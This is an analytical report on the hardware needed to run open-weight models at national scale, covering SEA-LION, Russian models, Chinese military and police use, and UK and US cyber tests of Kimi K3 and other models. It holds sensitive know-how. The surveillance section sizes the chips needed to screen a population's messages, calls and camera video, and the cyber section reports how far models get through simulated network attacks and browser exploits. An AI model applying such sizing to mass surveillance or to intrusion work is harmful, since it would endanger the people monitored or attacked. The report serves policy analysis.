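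Moonshot's *deploy guidance* for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with about a trillion weights, gives results for a machine of this kind. The machine had two Intel processors and eight L20s, which are modest Nvidia cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. With 48 requests running at once, it read 640 tokens a second and wrote 24.5 in total. Each user would have waited about two seconds for every token, which is too slow for conversation. But the machine could write 2.1 million tokens, or about 1.6 million words, in a full day, which may be plenty for an office that processes documents overnight.

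Eight L20s have about the same combined peak speed as one H100. This machine would therefore add very little to a national count, even though it ran one of the best open models of spring 2026. K3 is nearly three times as large as that model and uses about three times as many weights per token, so a similar machine would need much more ordinary memory and would probably run K3 at a third of the speed or less.

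### From one copy to a national service

Suppose a government gives a million public employees access to K3, each employee asks ten questions a day, and each answer takes 20,000 tokens, including reasoning. The service would have to generate 200 billion tokens a day, or an average of 2.3 million a second.

This would take 34,000 chips at the rate LMSYS measured for coding agents, about 68 tokens a second per chip. It would take about 900 at the rate of LMSYS's fastest set-up, 2,633 tokens a second per chip, but that rate counts tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so 900 is too low. The true requirement is probably between these two figures, and it would be higher if most of the questions arrived during office hours. If the employees accepted short answers of 500 tokens, the range would fall to about 20 to 900 chips.

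If country B's 200 chips in the earlier example were of this kind, it could run several copies of K3 and provide the model to its central bank, its army and a few research institutes. But it could meet only 0.6 to 23 per cent of its public employees' demand for long answers, while country A, with 100,000 chips, could meet all of it at either rate and have most of its chips left for everyone else. The chip count is a fair guide to this difference in volume, but not to whether a country can run the model at all.

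## Singapore and Russia: national AI built on downloaded models

Singapore can buy advanced chips from American companies, while Russia is under a US arms embargo. Both countries have language models that officials or large companies present as national achievements, and some in each country started as Chinese models.

No complete record of either country's chips exists, but the 2025 American export rule gives a comparison of what each could legally buy. Singapore would have been in the middle tier, with a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s, while Russia's allowance was effectively zero. Singapore's national programme nevertheless adapts foreign weights, while Russia's largest bank reports training its models from scratch. This is the opposite of what an analyst would expect from the two countries' legal access to chips.

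### SEA-LION's move to Qwen

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). Computer Weekly reports that earlier versions aimed to give the region a sovereign capability, so that its data would not be just a minor part of American models. AI Singapore built the third generation on small models from Meta and Google. In November 2025, it released a version that starts from the weights of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's model with 32 billion weights. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave technical support with the training.

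AI Singapore built fourth-generation models on both Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 3. The Gemma version ranked fourth out of 55 on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, and first in Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. That category excludes the largest open models and all closed ones, and AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself. The ranking is good evidence that SEA-LION is strong for its size, but it doesn't show how far the model trails the frontier.

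Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The Singapore version added about 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages and, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, about 8 million question-and-answer pairs. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The 100 billion tokens therefore took about:

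6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations

Thirty-two H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do this training in 18 days, for about $27,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Alibaba's original training took 360 times as many operations. Even if experiments and failed runs multiplied Singapore's total by ten, the chips would have been a small expense for a government.

The next version, from May 2026, needed no extra pre-training. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes how the team started from a newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights and distilled a much larger Qwen model into it, training the smaller model to match the probabilities that the larger one gave to each possible next token. Closed services rarely reveal these probabilities in full, so the method works best for a team that has the larger model's weights. The finished model fits on a single H100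 and generates 49 tokens a second for one user.

Anyone may download this model and use it commercially, so AI Singapore cannot know everyone who runs it. The model card gives no usage figures. It also warns that the model has not had safety training, so each ministry or company that adopts it would have to do that training itself.

### What Russian developers reused

A developer who starts from published weights avoids nearly all the cost of pre-training. One who copies only a published design avoids many experiments but still has to pay for pre-training. Developers can also train on a foreign model's answers, however they obtained their own weights.

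T-Tech, which belongs to the same group as the Russian bank T-Bank, builds its models on published weights. It built its first T-pro model on Qwen 2.5, according to the model card *T-pro-it-1.0*. T-Tech's paper *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a successor based on Qwen3-32B, the same model AI Singapore chose. T-Tech trained it on another 40 billion tokens, about half of them in Russian, and then on about 500,000 examples. Larger Chinese models generated most of the answers in this training data. Qwen3-235B rewrote every response in the 40 billion tokens, and Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 generated the candidate answers for most of the examples.

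Sber, Russia's largest bank, copied the design of DeepSeek V3 for GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it released in November 2025 (Business Report, *Europe's largest open-source AI release*, 2025). Sber's developer notes, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, call the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but state that Sber trained it from scratch, without anyone else's weights. Both models use a mixture-of-experts structure, and they share a way of compressing the cache and a method of predicting several tokens at once. Sber had borrowed from DeepSeek before. The file list for an earlier model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, includes a program named "modelling_deepseek.py", and this kind of file defines a model's structure but does not contain its weights.

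The evidence that Sber trained from scratch comes mostly from Sber. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion weights, more than DeepSeek's model, so it is not an unaltered copy, but developers can also enlarge a model they have downloaded. Sber published checkpoints from different points in the training of its 2026 flagship, which outsiders could study to test its account. Even a model trained from scratch can learn from foreign models' answers. Sber used about 5.5 trillion tokens of machine-written text and does not say in its notes which models wrote it.

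Less is documented about the models of Yandex, Russia's main search company. T-Tech's researchers describe the small open model YandexGPT 5 Lite as fully pre-trained, and PromptLayer's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* reports a design similar to Meta's Llama and training on 15 trillion tokens. For Yandex's newer and much larger Alice AI LLM, LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an entry in an online directory, reports that Yandex started from open weights and then ran full pre-training on its own data. The entry does not name the original model or give a source, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, it complicates the claim of Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive quoted by the Russian industry group AI Alliance, that Alice is among the foundations of Russia's "sovereign AI".

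| Model | Developer | Starting weights | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | AI Singapore | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5 | AI Singapore | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6 |
| T-pro 2.0 | T-Tech | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3 with a new vocabulary |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | None, by Sber's account | Modelled on DeepSeek V3 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | None named | Sber's own, with some DeepSeek features |
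| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | None, by T-Tech's account | Similar to Llama |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Open weights, by one unsourced account | Mixture-of-experts |

### How the Russian models score

T-Tech tested its model on T-Math, a set of 331 problems from Russian school olympiads. T-pro 2.0 solved 54 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Sber's GigaChat 2 Max and 13 per cent for YandexGPT 5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 11 per cent, so foreign origin alone doesn't explain the gap. Most of it is probably due to T-pro 2.0's ability to reason at length before answering, which the other three models lack. T-Tech got that ability with the download, since the original Qwen3-32B solved 53 per cent.

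Sber's later *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* did not close the gap, although it has more than 20 times as many weights as T-pro. It solved 30 per cent of T-Math in Sber's own tests. It too answers without long reasoning.

T-Tech's training made more difference in conversation. T-pro scored higher than the original Qwen model on two sets of difficult Russian requests, with 91 against 84 on one and 73 against 60 on the other. On graduate-level science questions in Russian, the score fell slightly, from 61 to 59. A DeepSeek model judged the conversations and may have favoured T-pro because an earlier DeepSeek model had written some of the training answers.

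Sber published its current flagship model in July 2026. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, reports an average score of 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. GigaChat is ahead on MERA, a Russian-language test (67.3 to 61.7), but far behind on command-line tasks (13.5 to 29.2). DeepSeek had already released some V4 models by then, and Sber's card includes one of them in its comparison of base models, but not in its comparison of finished models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 the same month, so a Russian company with enough chips to run it could probably have downloaded a much better model than the one Sber had trained.

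GigaChat 3.5 is easier to run, however. Its 432 billion weights take up 432 gigabytes at eight bits each, so they fit on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The previous flagship's 702 billion weights were too large for such a server, and Sber's example for running that model uses two. Kimi K3 took 32 H100s. For a company that struggles to buy chips, needing one server instead of two may matter more than a few benchmark points.

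According to IT Brief UK, Sber says the model can analyse contracts, technical regulations, reports and other long documents. T-Tech builds its AI into its own products, and Yandex sells access to businesses. About 60 per cent of the business requests Yandex receives involve texts and documents, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). Yandex's developers say that its cheaper model, Alice AI LLM Flash, beats GPT-5.4 mini in 56 per cent of business tasks, though GPT-5.4 mini is a small model. Yandex also appears to offer DeepSeek alongside its own models, judging by Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio*.

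### What a country gets for its money

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a portfolio of more modest capabilities for states that cannot afford frontier training. Their estimates help readers judge the scale of SEA-LION and the Russian models, though Woodward and Rogoyski discuss neither.

| Capability | Estimated cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps services running if a foreign model is withdrawn |
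| Control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Limits what foreigners can see |
| Adapting an open model to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Serves needs the market neglects |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Lets the state judge and operate what it has |

The $27,000 calculated for SEA-LION's extra pre-training is less than 1 per cent of even a $3 million adaptation. If Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate is about right, most of the money goes on collecting text, writing examples, testing and salaries, which a chip count cannot measure.

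Their estimate for domestic machines is realistic for a small model. T-Tech's public demonstration of T-pro supports about 20 simultaneous users on one H100. If a government has a million employees and 2 per cent of them use the model at any moment, it needs 1,000 H100s, or about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The same budget might not be enough for Kimi K3. At July 2026 rental prices, $100 million a year would pay for about 2,000 B300s. In the earlier example, a million employees asking K3 for long answers needed between 900 and 34,000 chips of similar quality, so $100 million might cover all of the demand or only a small part of it.

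Woodward and Rogoyski see limits to what this spending achieves. In cybersecurity, they think older models can already sort through logs, review code and decide which software to patch first. But they add that attackers can use the newest models, so a country whose defenders rely on older ones remains at a disadvantage.

The height of that floor depends on which model a country runs. SEA-LION v4.5 is small, so it probably lags further behind the frontier than the best open models do. But with enough hardware, Singapore's defenders could run Kimi K3 for difficult technical work and keep SEA-LION for conversations in Malay or Thai. A country's national model can therefore make its access to AI look worse than it is.

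### What still limits use

A country that downloads a model still needs skilled staff to adapt it. AI Singapore credits 41 staff on the model card for SEA-LION v4.5, even though the model involved no pre-training. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that engineers tend to move to the countries with the best AI infrastructure, so a small state may train people whom American companies then hire.

Good data takes work even when raw material is plentiful. T-Tech began with about 14 million instructions from public collections and kept 468,000 after removing duplicates and weak examples. At AI Singapore, linguists and native speakers adapted English tests so the questions would sound natural in each language. Without such tests, a team could make its model worse and not notice.

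The language of a text also affects how much of it a chip can process. Qwen3 splits a word into an average of 3.63 tokens across eight languages that use the Cyrillic alphabet. T-Tech replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones, which reduced the average to 2.71. The same number of tokens now covers about a third more text, which is like adding a third more chips. T-Tech also nearly doubled the model's writing speed by adding a small drafting model, a method LMSYS also used for Kimi K3. AI Singapore kept Qwen's vocabulary, so SEA-LION doesn't get a similar reduction in tokens for Thai or Tamil.

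Electricity is a minor constraint at this scale. A thousand H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, roughly a quarter of what Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI. A state that only runs models avoids most of that demand.

Dependence on the next release is harder to plan for. AI Singapore replaced its Qwen base with a newer one within about six months, and T-Tech has moved from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3. Both gained better reasoning that Alibaba had paid for. If Alibaba stopped publishing, both could keep their current models indefinitely but would begin to fall behind. Alibaba could stop without any government order. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned abruptly, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*, and a successor or the company's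 owners could choose a different strategy.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, along with an open-weight fallback stored and run domestically. AI Singapore already has some of this protection because it builds on both Qwen and Gemma. Sber has a different kind of protection because it can train a successor without waiting for DeepSeek, if it can get enough chips.

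### Would a chip count have predicted this?

A chip count would have predicted very little about Singapore or T-Tech. The extra pre-training for SEA-LION would take less than three weeks on 32 H100s, and T-Tech's would take about a week on the same chips. Almost any country could find or rent that many. Whether it then produces a useful national model depends on its staff, its data and its willingness to pay for both.

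Sber's models do require a large number of chips. GigaChat 3 Ultra uses 36 billion weights for each token. If training used each of the 5.5 trillion machine-written tokens once, that part alone took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 60 times as many as SEA-LION's extra pre-training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 35 days to do this. The full training must have taken longer, because the corpus also includes books, academic papers and code.

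An accurate count of Russia's chips would therefore have shown that Sber could train a model of this kind, but counting only licensed American exports since the embargo would have turned up almost no chips. Sber's model cards do not identify its hardware, which could include chips bought before the sanctions, smuggled chips, Chinese chips or machines abroad. A list of large clusters might also have missed this hardware, since 1,000 H100s is about half the minimum size for a new entry on Epoch AI's list in March 2025.

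Even an accurate compute count could not have shown which country would train its own model. Singapore had easier access to chips and could have pre-trained a large model, but AI Singapore adapted published ones at a tiny fraction of the cost. Sber paid for pre-training and got a model that scores about the same as one DeepSeek had already released for free. It also gained engineers who know how to train a large model, and it will need them if Chinese companies stop publishing theirs.

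## Open models in policing, surveillance and war

An army or a police force can download the same weights that AI Singapore or T-Tech did without telling anyone. The evidence that some have done so comes from research papers, purchasing notices, contracts, and people who used ChatGPT alongside other models. Nearly all of it concerns China. A paper can show that researchers built a prototype, and a public request for bids that a unit wanted to buy something, but neither proves that anything went into service.

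### From a research paper to army contracts

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers built it on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, according to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024). Meta had released that model almost a year earlier, and it can run on one gaming graphics card.

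Meta's terms for Llama 3 prohibit military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the terms are hard to enforce because anyone who has the weights can modify the model. The ChatBIT paper is good evidence that army researchers could adapt an open model, but weak evidence that any unit used the adapted model.

The Chinese army wanted AI well before DeepSeek published R1. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the army issued in 2023 and 2024, covering fields such as command, surveillance and targeting. Later requests name particular models. In one from August 2025, described in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick), a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse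 flight paths. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

In May 2025, a Chinese army laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's weights. Three H100s could hold both models at 16 bits per weight, so the laboratory may have wanted the rest for training or for running many simulations. China could not legally buy H100s, and the request does not show whether the laboratory got them.

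A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found more notices. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), an Indian news agency's summary of the findings, mentions an October 2024 request to run models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network. In another notice, dated July 10, the army specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking computer systems, and asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice in Anhui province, so both notices may concern the same project. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

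A tender doesn't always lead to a purchase. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 request for AI-powered robot dogs, according to its report in BusinessWorld. A signed contract is better evidence of a purchase, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* shows that private companies have won most of the army's contracts for tools that include DeepSeek. One of these companies, 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips and has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi. Ten million renminbi is about $1.4 million, enough to rent the smallest server that runs Kimi K3 for more than three years.

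These contracts show that the army has paid for DeepSeek tools, but not how many soldiers use them or how well they work. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Secret purchases would not appear there. One senior aircraft designer said in 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek, but for aeronautical research rather than combat.

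### What OpenAI saw of police and propaganda work

OpenAI can observe only people who use its own services, but it has found several who also used open models, usually when they asked ChatGPT to fix their code or polish their reports.

The earliest of these cases appears in OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025). The company banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, whose operators were writing sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. According to the pitches, the tool would look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. One operator used ChatGPT to debug code that most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, for the analysis. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code, or verify a claim that the tool's findings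 had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents.

A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was editing status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on this in one province and that its teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a program that finds objects in images. The reports also described wider use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open models on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about the models, and officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors. But its investigators found online accounts and hashtags that closely matched other parts of the reports.

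The same case shows how little a closed developer can do by refusing. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then banned the account, but it could not control any models running on the police's own machines.

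The American security expert Bruce Schneier predicted this loss of visibility in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), which comments on an earlier OpenAI report. He expected malicious users to be running their models locally within a year. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese propaganda campaigns whose operators were still using ChatGPT. OpenAI does not know why they used it when strong Chinese models were free to download.

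Chinese police researchers have ambitious proposals for DeepSeek, such as analysing faces, vehicles and crowds in live video. The Jamestown Foundation judges that most of these applications are still pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. It cites a 2024 book for this, which is a reasonable source on how Chinese police forces work but predates DeepSeek's R1 model. The evidence for police use is therefore weaker than the evidence for army purchases, and the extent of both is unclear.

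### States other than China

No comparably documented case shows another country's police or army using an open model. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) warns that the main danger of AI in authoritarian countries is the ability to suppress any protest. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The network's operators used ChatGPT to translate and write posts, which is evidence of demand for language models but not of open models in use.

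The lack of cases may reflect where researchers can look. The Chinese army publishes many of its tenders, and American analysts read them closely. A smaller state could buy a surveillance product without knowing which model it contains. The chairmen of the two House committees point out that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A police force could also install a model on an existing server, leaving no contract for researchers to find.

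### Which tasks need a frontier model

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for any task with a performance ceiling, where an old model may already do everything the user needs.

Sorting messages is usually such a task, because the model only has to decide, for instance, whether a message is about a protest. The developers in the "Peer Review" case thought a model with eight billion weights was enough. Collecting the material can be harder than sorting it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, reports that researchers linked to Chinese law enforcement had to collect data from hidden sites as well as devise tools to classify it.

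States no longer need the best model to translate between widely written languages either. Slang, coded language and languages with little published text are harder to translate, but a state can cheaply adapt a model to them, as AI Singapore did for Southeast Asian languages.

Matching records depends even less on the model. OpenAI reports that Chinese government entities once asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people they had labelled as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Such a system needs ticket sales, identity numbers and border records in compatible formats. Ordinary database software can do most of the matching, and a language model helps mainly with misspelled names and written notes.

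Open models can produce the fluent writing that propaganda needs, but fluency does not guarantee an audience. The police user in OpenAI's February 2026 report recorded more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. Across its cases, OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than whether AI had written the posts. A stronger model might still help with idiom. The campaign against Takaichi began with a clumsy Japanese hashtag, and its operators seem to have replaced it with a more natural one within weeks.

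Intelligence analysis includes routine work, such as extracting names and dates from captured documents, and contests with an adversary, such as judging which of two conflicting reports was planted to deceive. A better model could help a great deal in those contests, and a confident mistake could do serious damage. Breaking into defended networks is also a contest with an adversary, and governments have tested open models on it directly.

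A model that guides a weapon must fit on the weapon, react quickly and keep working when an enemy jams its communications. Some Chinese military researchers consider DeepSeek compact enough for drones. Others, at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, think R1 is far too large for small autonomous vehicles, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Both may be right if the first group means one of the small distilled models. The academy's researchers also warn of unstable outputs, including overly aggressive choices of target. A larger model might choose better, but it would have to run elsewhere and send its instructions over a link that the enemy can jam.

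McFaul and Bresnick instead argue from the army's tenders that restricting China's supply of American-designed chips would slow Chinese AI companies, which trained many of these models on such chips, and therefore the army that uses the models. This is plausible for contests, where the army needs each new generation of models, but much weaker for translation or sorting, where the army already has weights that are good enough and nobody can take them back.

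### Screening a country's messages

Suppose a state wants a small model to screen the messages of ten million adults, who each send 50 messages a day averaging 30 tokens. The model would have to process 500 million messages a day, or 15 billion tokens, which is about 174,000 tokens a second.

The job takes about 17 chips, assuming each reads 10,000 tokens a second. That speed is realistic for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the "Peer Review" code. By the calculation used earlier for Kimi K3, an H100 running at 20 per cent of its peak speed would read about 12,400 tokens a second, so 14 H100s, or about two servers, would be enough.

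Kimi K3 needs 13 times as many operations per token. Reading everything would take 37 H100s at their theoretical peak, or about 180 at 20 per cent of peak. The last row of the table uses the speed that SGLang's developers measured on newer chips.

| Model and chip | Tokens read per second per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, assumed speed | 10,000 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H100 at 20% of peak | 12,400 | 14 |
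| Kimi K3, H100 at theoretical peak | 4,750 | 37 |
| Kimi K3, H100 at 20% of peak | 950 | 183 |
| Kimi K3, GB200 as measured | 4,550 | 38 |

In practice, the state would need chips in whole sets, because one copy of K3 takes 32 H100s, and SGLang's developers ran theirs on 16 GB200s. It would need six sets of H100s (192 chips) or three sets of GB200s (48 chips).

The table covers only reading. A small model can answer with a single word, but K3 always writes out its reasoning first. If it wrote just 100 tokens about each message, it would generate 50 billion tokens a day. That would take about 8,500 chips at the rate LMSYS measured for coding agents, or 220 at the rate of its fastest set-up, though that rate also counts tokens read. The strongest open model is therefore a poor choice for a first pass through everyone's messages.

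The model also has to process instructions, but they are the same for every message, so the software can cache them and avoid most of this work. Without caching, adding 200 tokens of instructions to every 30-token message would make the small model read almost eight times as many tokens, and it would need about 110 chips.

Even 110 chips are far too few to show up in a national count. In a country with a billion adults, the small model would need about 1,400 H100s, still too few for Epoch AI to have listed them as a new cluster in March 2025.

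### Speech, video and false alarms

Phone calls take more computing than messages because another model must first turn the speech into text. If each of the ten million adults talks for ten minutes a day, an average of about 69,000 people are speaking at any moment. If one chip could transcribe 200 voices at once, which is again an assumption, the work would take nearly 350 chips. The transcripts would add about 20 billion tokens a day, more than the messages do.

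Analysing video takes even more compute. Suppose a city has 100,000 cameras and a model with eight billion weights processes one picture a second from each, at 1,000 tokens per picture. That is 100 million tokens a second, which would occupy about 8,100 H100s at the speed in the table. Police can avoid most of this by using a small specialised program such as YOLOv8 to find people and vehicles, and sending only a few pictures to a larger model. A state that wanted a language model to analyse every camera's footage continuously would need so many chips that a national count would be informative.

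A model's errors create work for the people who check its alerts. Suppose that one message in 100,000 is of real interest to the police, or 5,000 out of 500 million a day. A model that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would find 4,500 and raise about five million false alarms. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be genuine. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take more than 10,000 officers working eight-hour shifts.

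Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce that to about 1,050 officers. A staff of 300, the number of propaganda operators the ChatGPT user claimed for one province, could keep up only if the rate were below 0.03 per cent. A model's capability therefore matters more for its effect on accuracy than for its effect on reading speed. The state could also have K3 recheck the five million alerts. At 500 tokens of reasoning each, this would take between 11 and 430 chips, depending on which of the two LMSYS rates applied.

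Some governments would not check every alert. A regime willing to punish innocent people can tolerate a high error rate, and the fear this causes may discourage protest even when the model is wrong. But the regime would still have to choose whom to arrest, and arresting people at random would do little to stop the organisers it was looking for.

### Are chips ever the constraint?

Sceptics can argue that a shortage of AI chips seldom limits repression, which has worked without them for most of its history. A repressive state needs access to people's communications, officials who will share records, and police to act on what they learn. The operations described to OpenAI fit this view. Besides using fake accounts, officers reportedly interrogated a woman over a pro-Taiwan post and put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The user's reports repeatedly stressed the need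 to combine online and offline work. The Jamestown Foundation likewise describes local police bureaus as extraordinarily labour-intensive.

States differ greatly in their access to data. China's police can get messages from domestic companies such as the owner of WeChat. If a government's citizens use a foreign app with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read their messages, and the government cannot get the 15 billion tokens from the network however many chips it has. It would have to break into phones, recruit informers or ban the app.

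In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about labour. They discuss a Chinese law that took effect in 2026 and, among other things, forbids parents from instilling ideas harmful to "ethnic unity". They think only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. This is their expectation about enforcement, not evidence that the police have automated the work.

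The message example suggests that each side is partly right. A person who spent ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading all 500 million in a day would take about 174,000 people. Fourteen chips could do that reading, but people would still have to question suspects and put up posters, and a high false-alarm rate would create work for thousands of officers. An open model therefore removes one large labour cost for a state that already has the data and the police, but buying more chips would help very little if a state lacks either.

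## Official cyber tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models better for breaking into computer networks than for any other coercive use of AI. Two government bodies do the official testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, runs similar tests. In July 2026 they published results for three Chinese open-weight models: GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

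### Short tasks and a simulated company network

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software or breaking codes. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

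GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged behind closed models by 6 to 10 months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using different tests. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, so a badly configured server is unlikely to have distorted the result.

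AISI's other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

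AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but V4-Pro only on the short tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Either problem would stop a model from carrying out a whole attack unaided, so for someone who wants it to do that, the longer lag on the networks is probably more relevant.

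The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could run V4-Pro on the full network 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

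### Kimi K3 against the best American models

The two institutes tested K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports K3's results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model tries to build an attack on each flaw, and its score depends on how much control the attack gains. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

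| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Most severe outcome, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in ten runs | None reported | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's own test two weeks earlier had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent instead of 24, so a difference of a few points between set-ups means little. K3's 44-point deficit is far too large to be explained by a difference in set-up.

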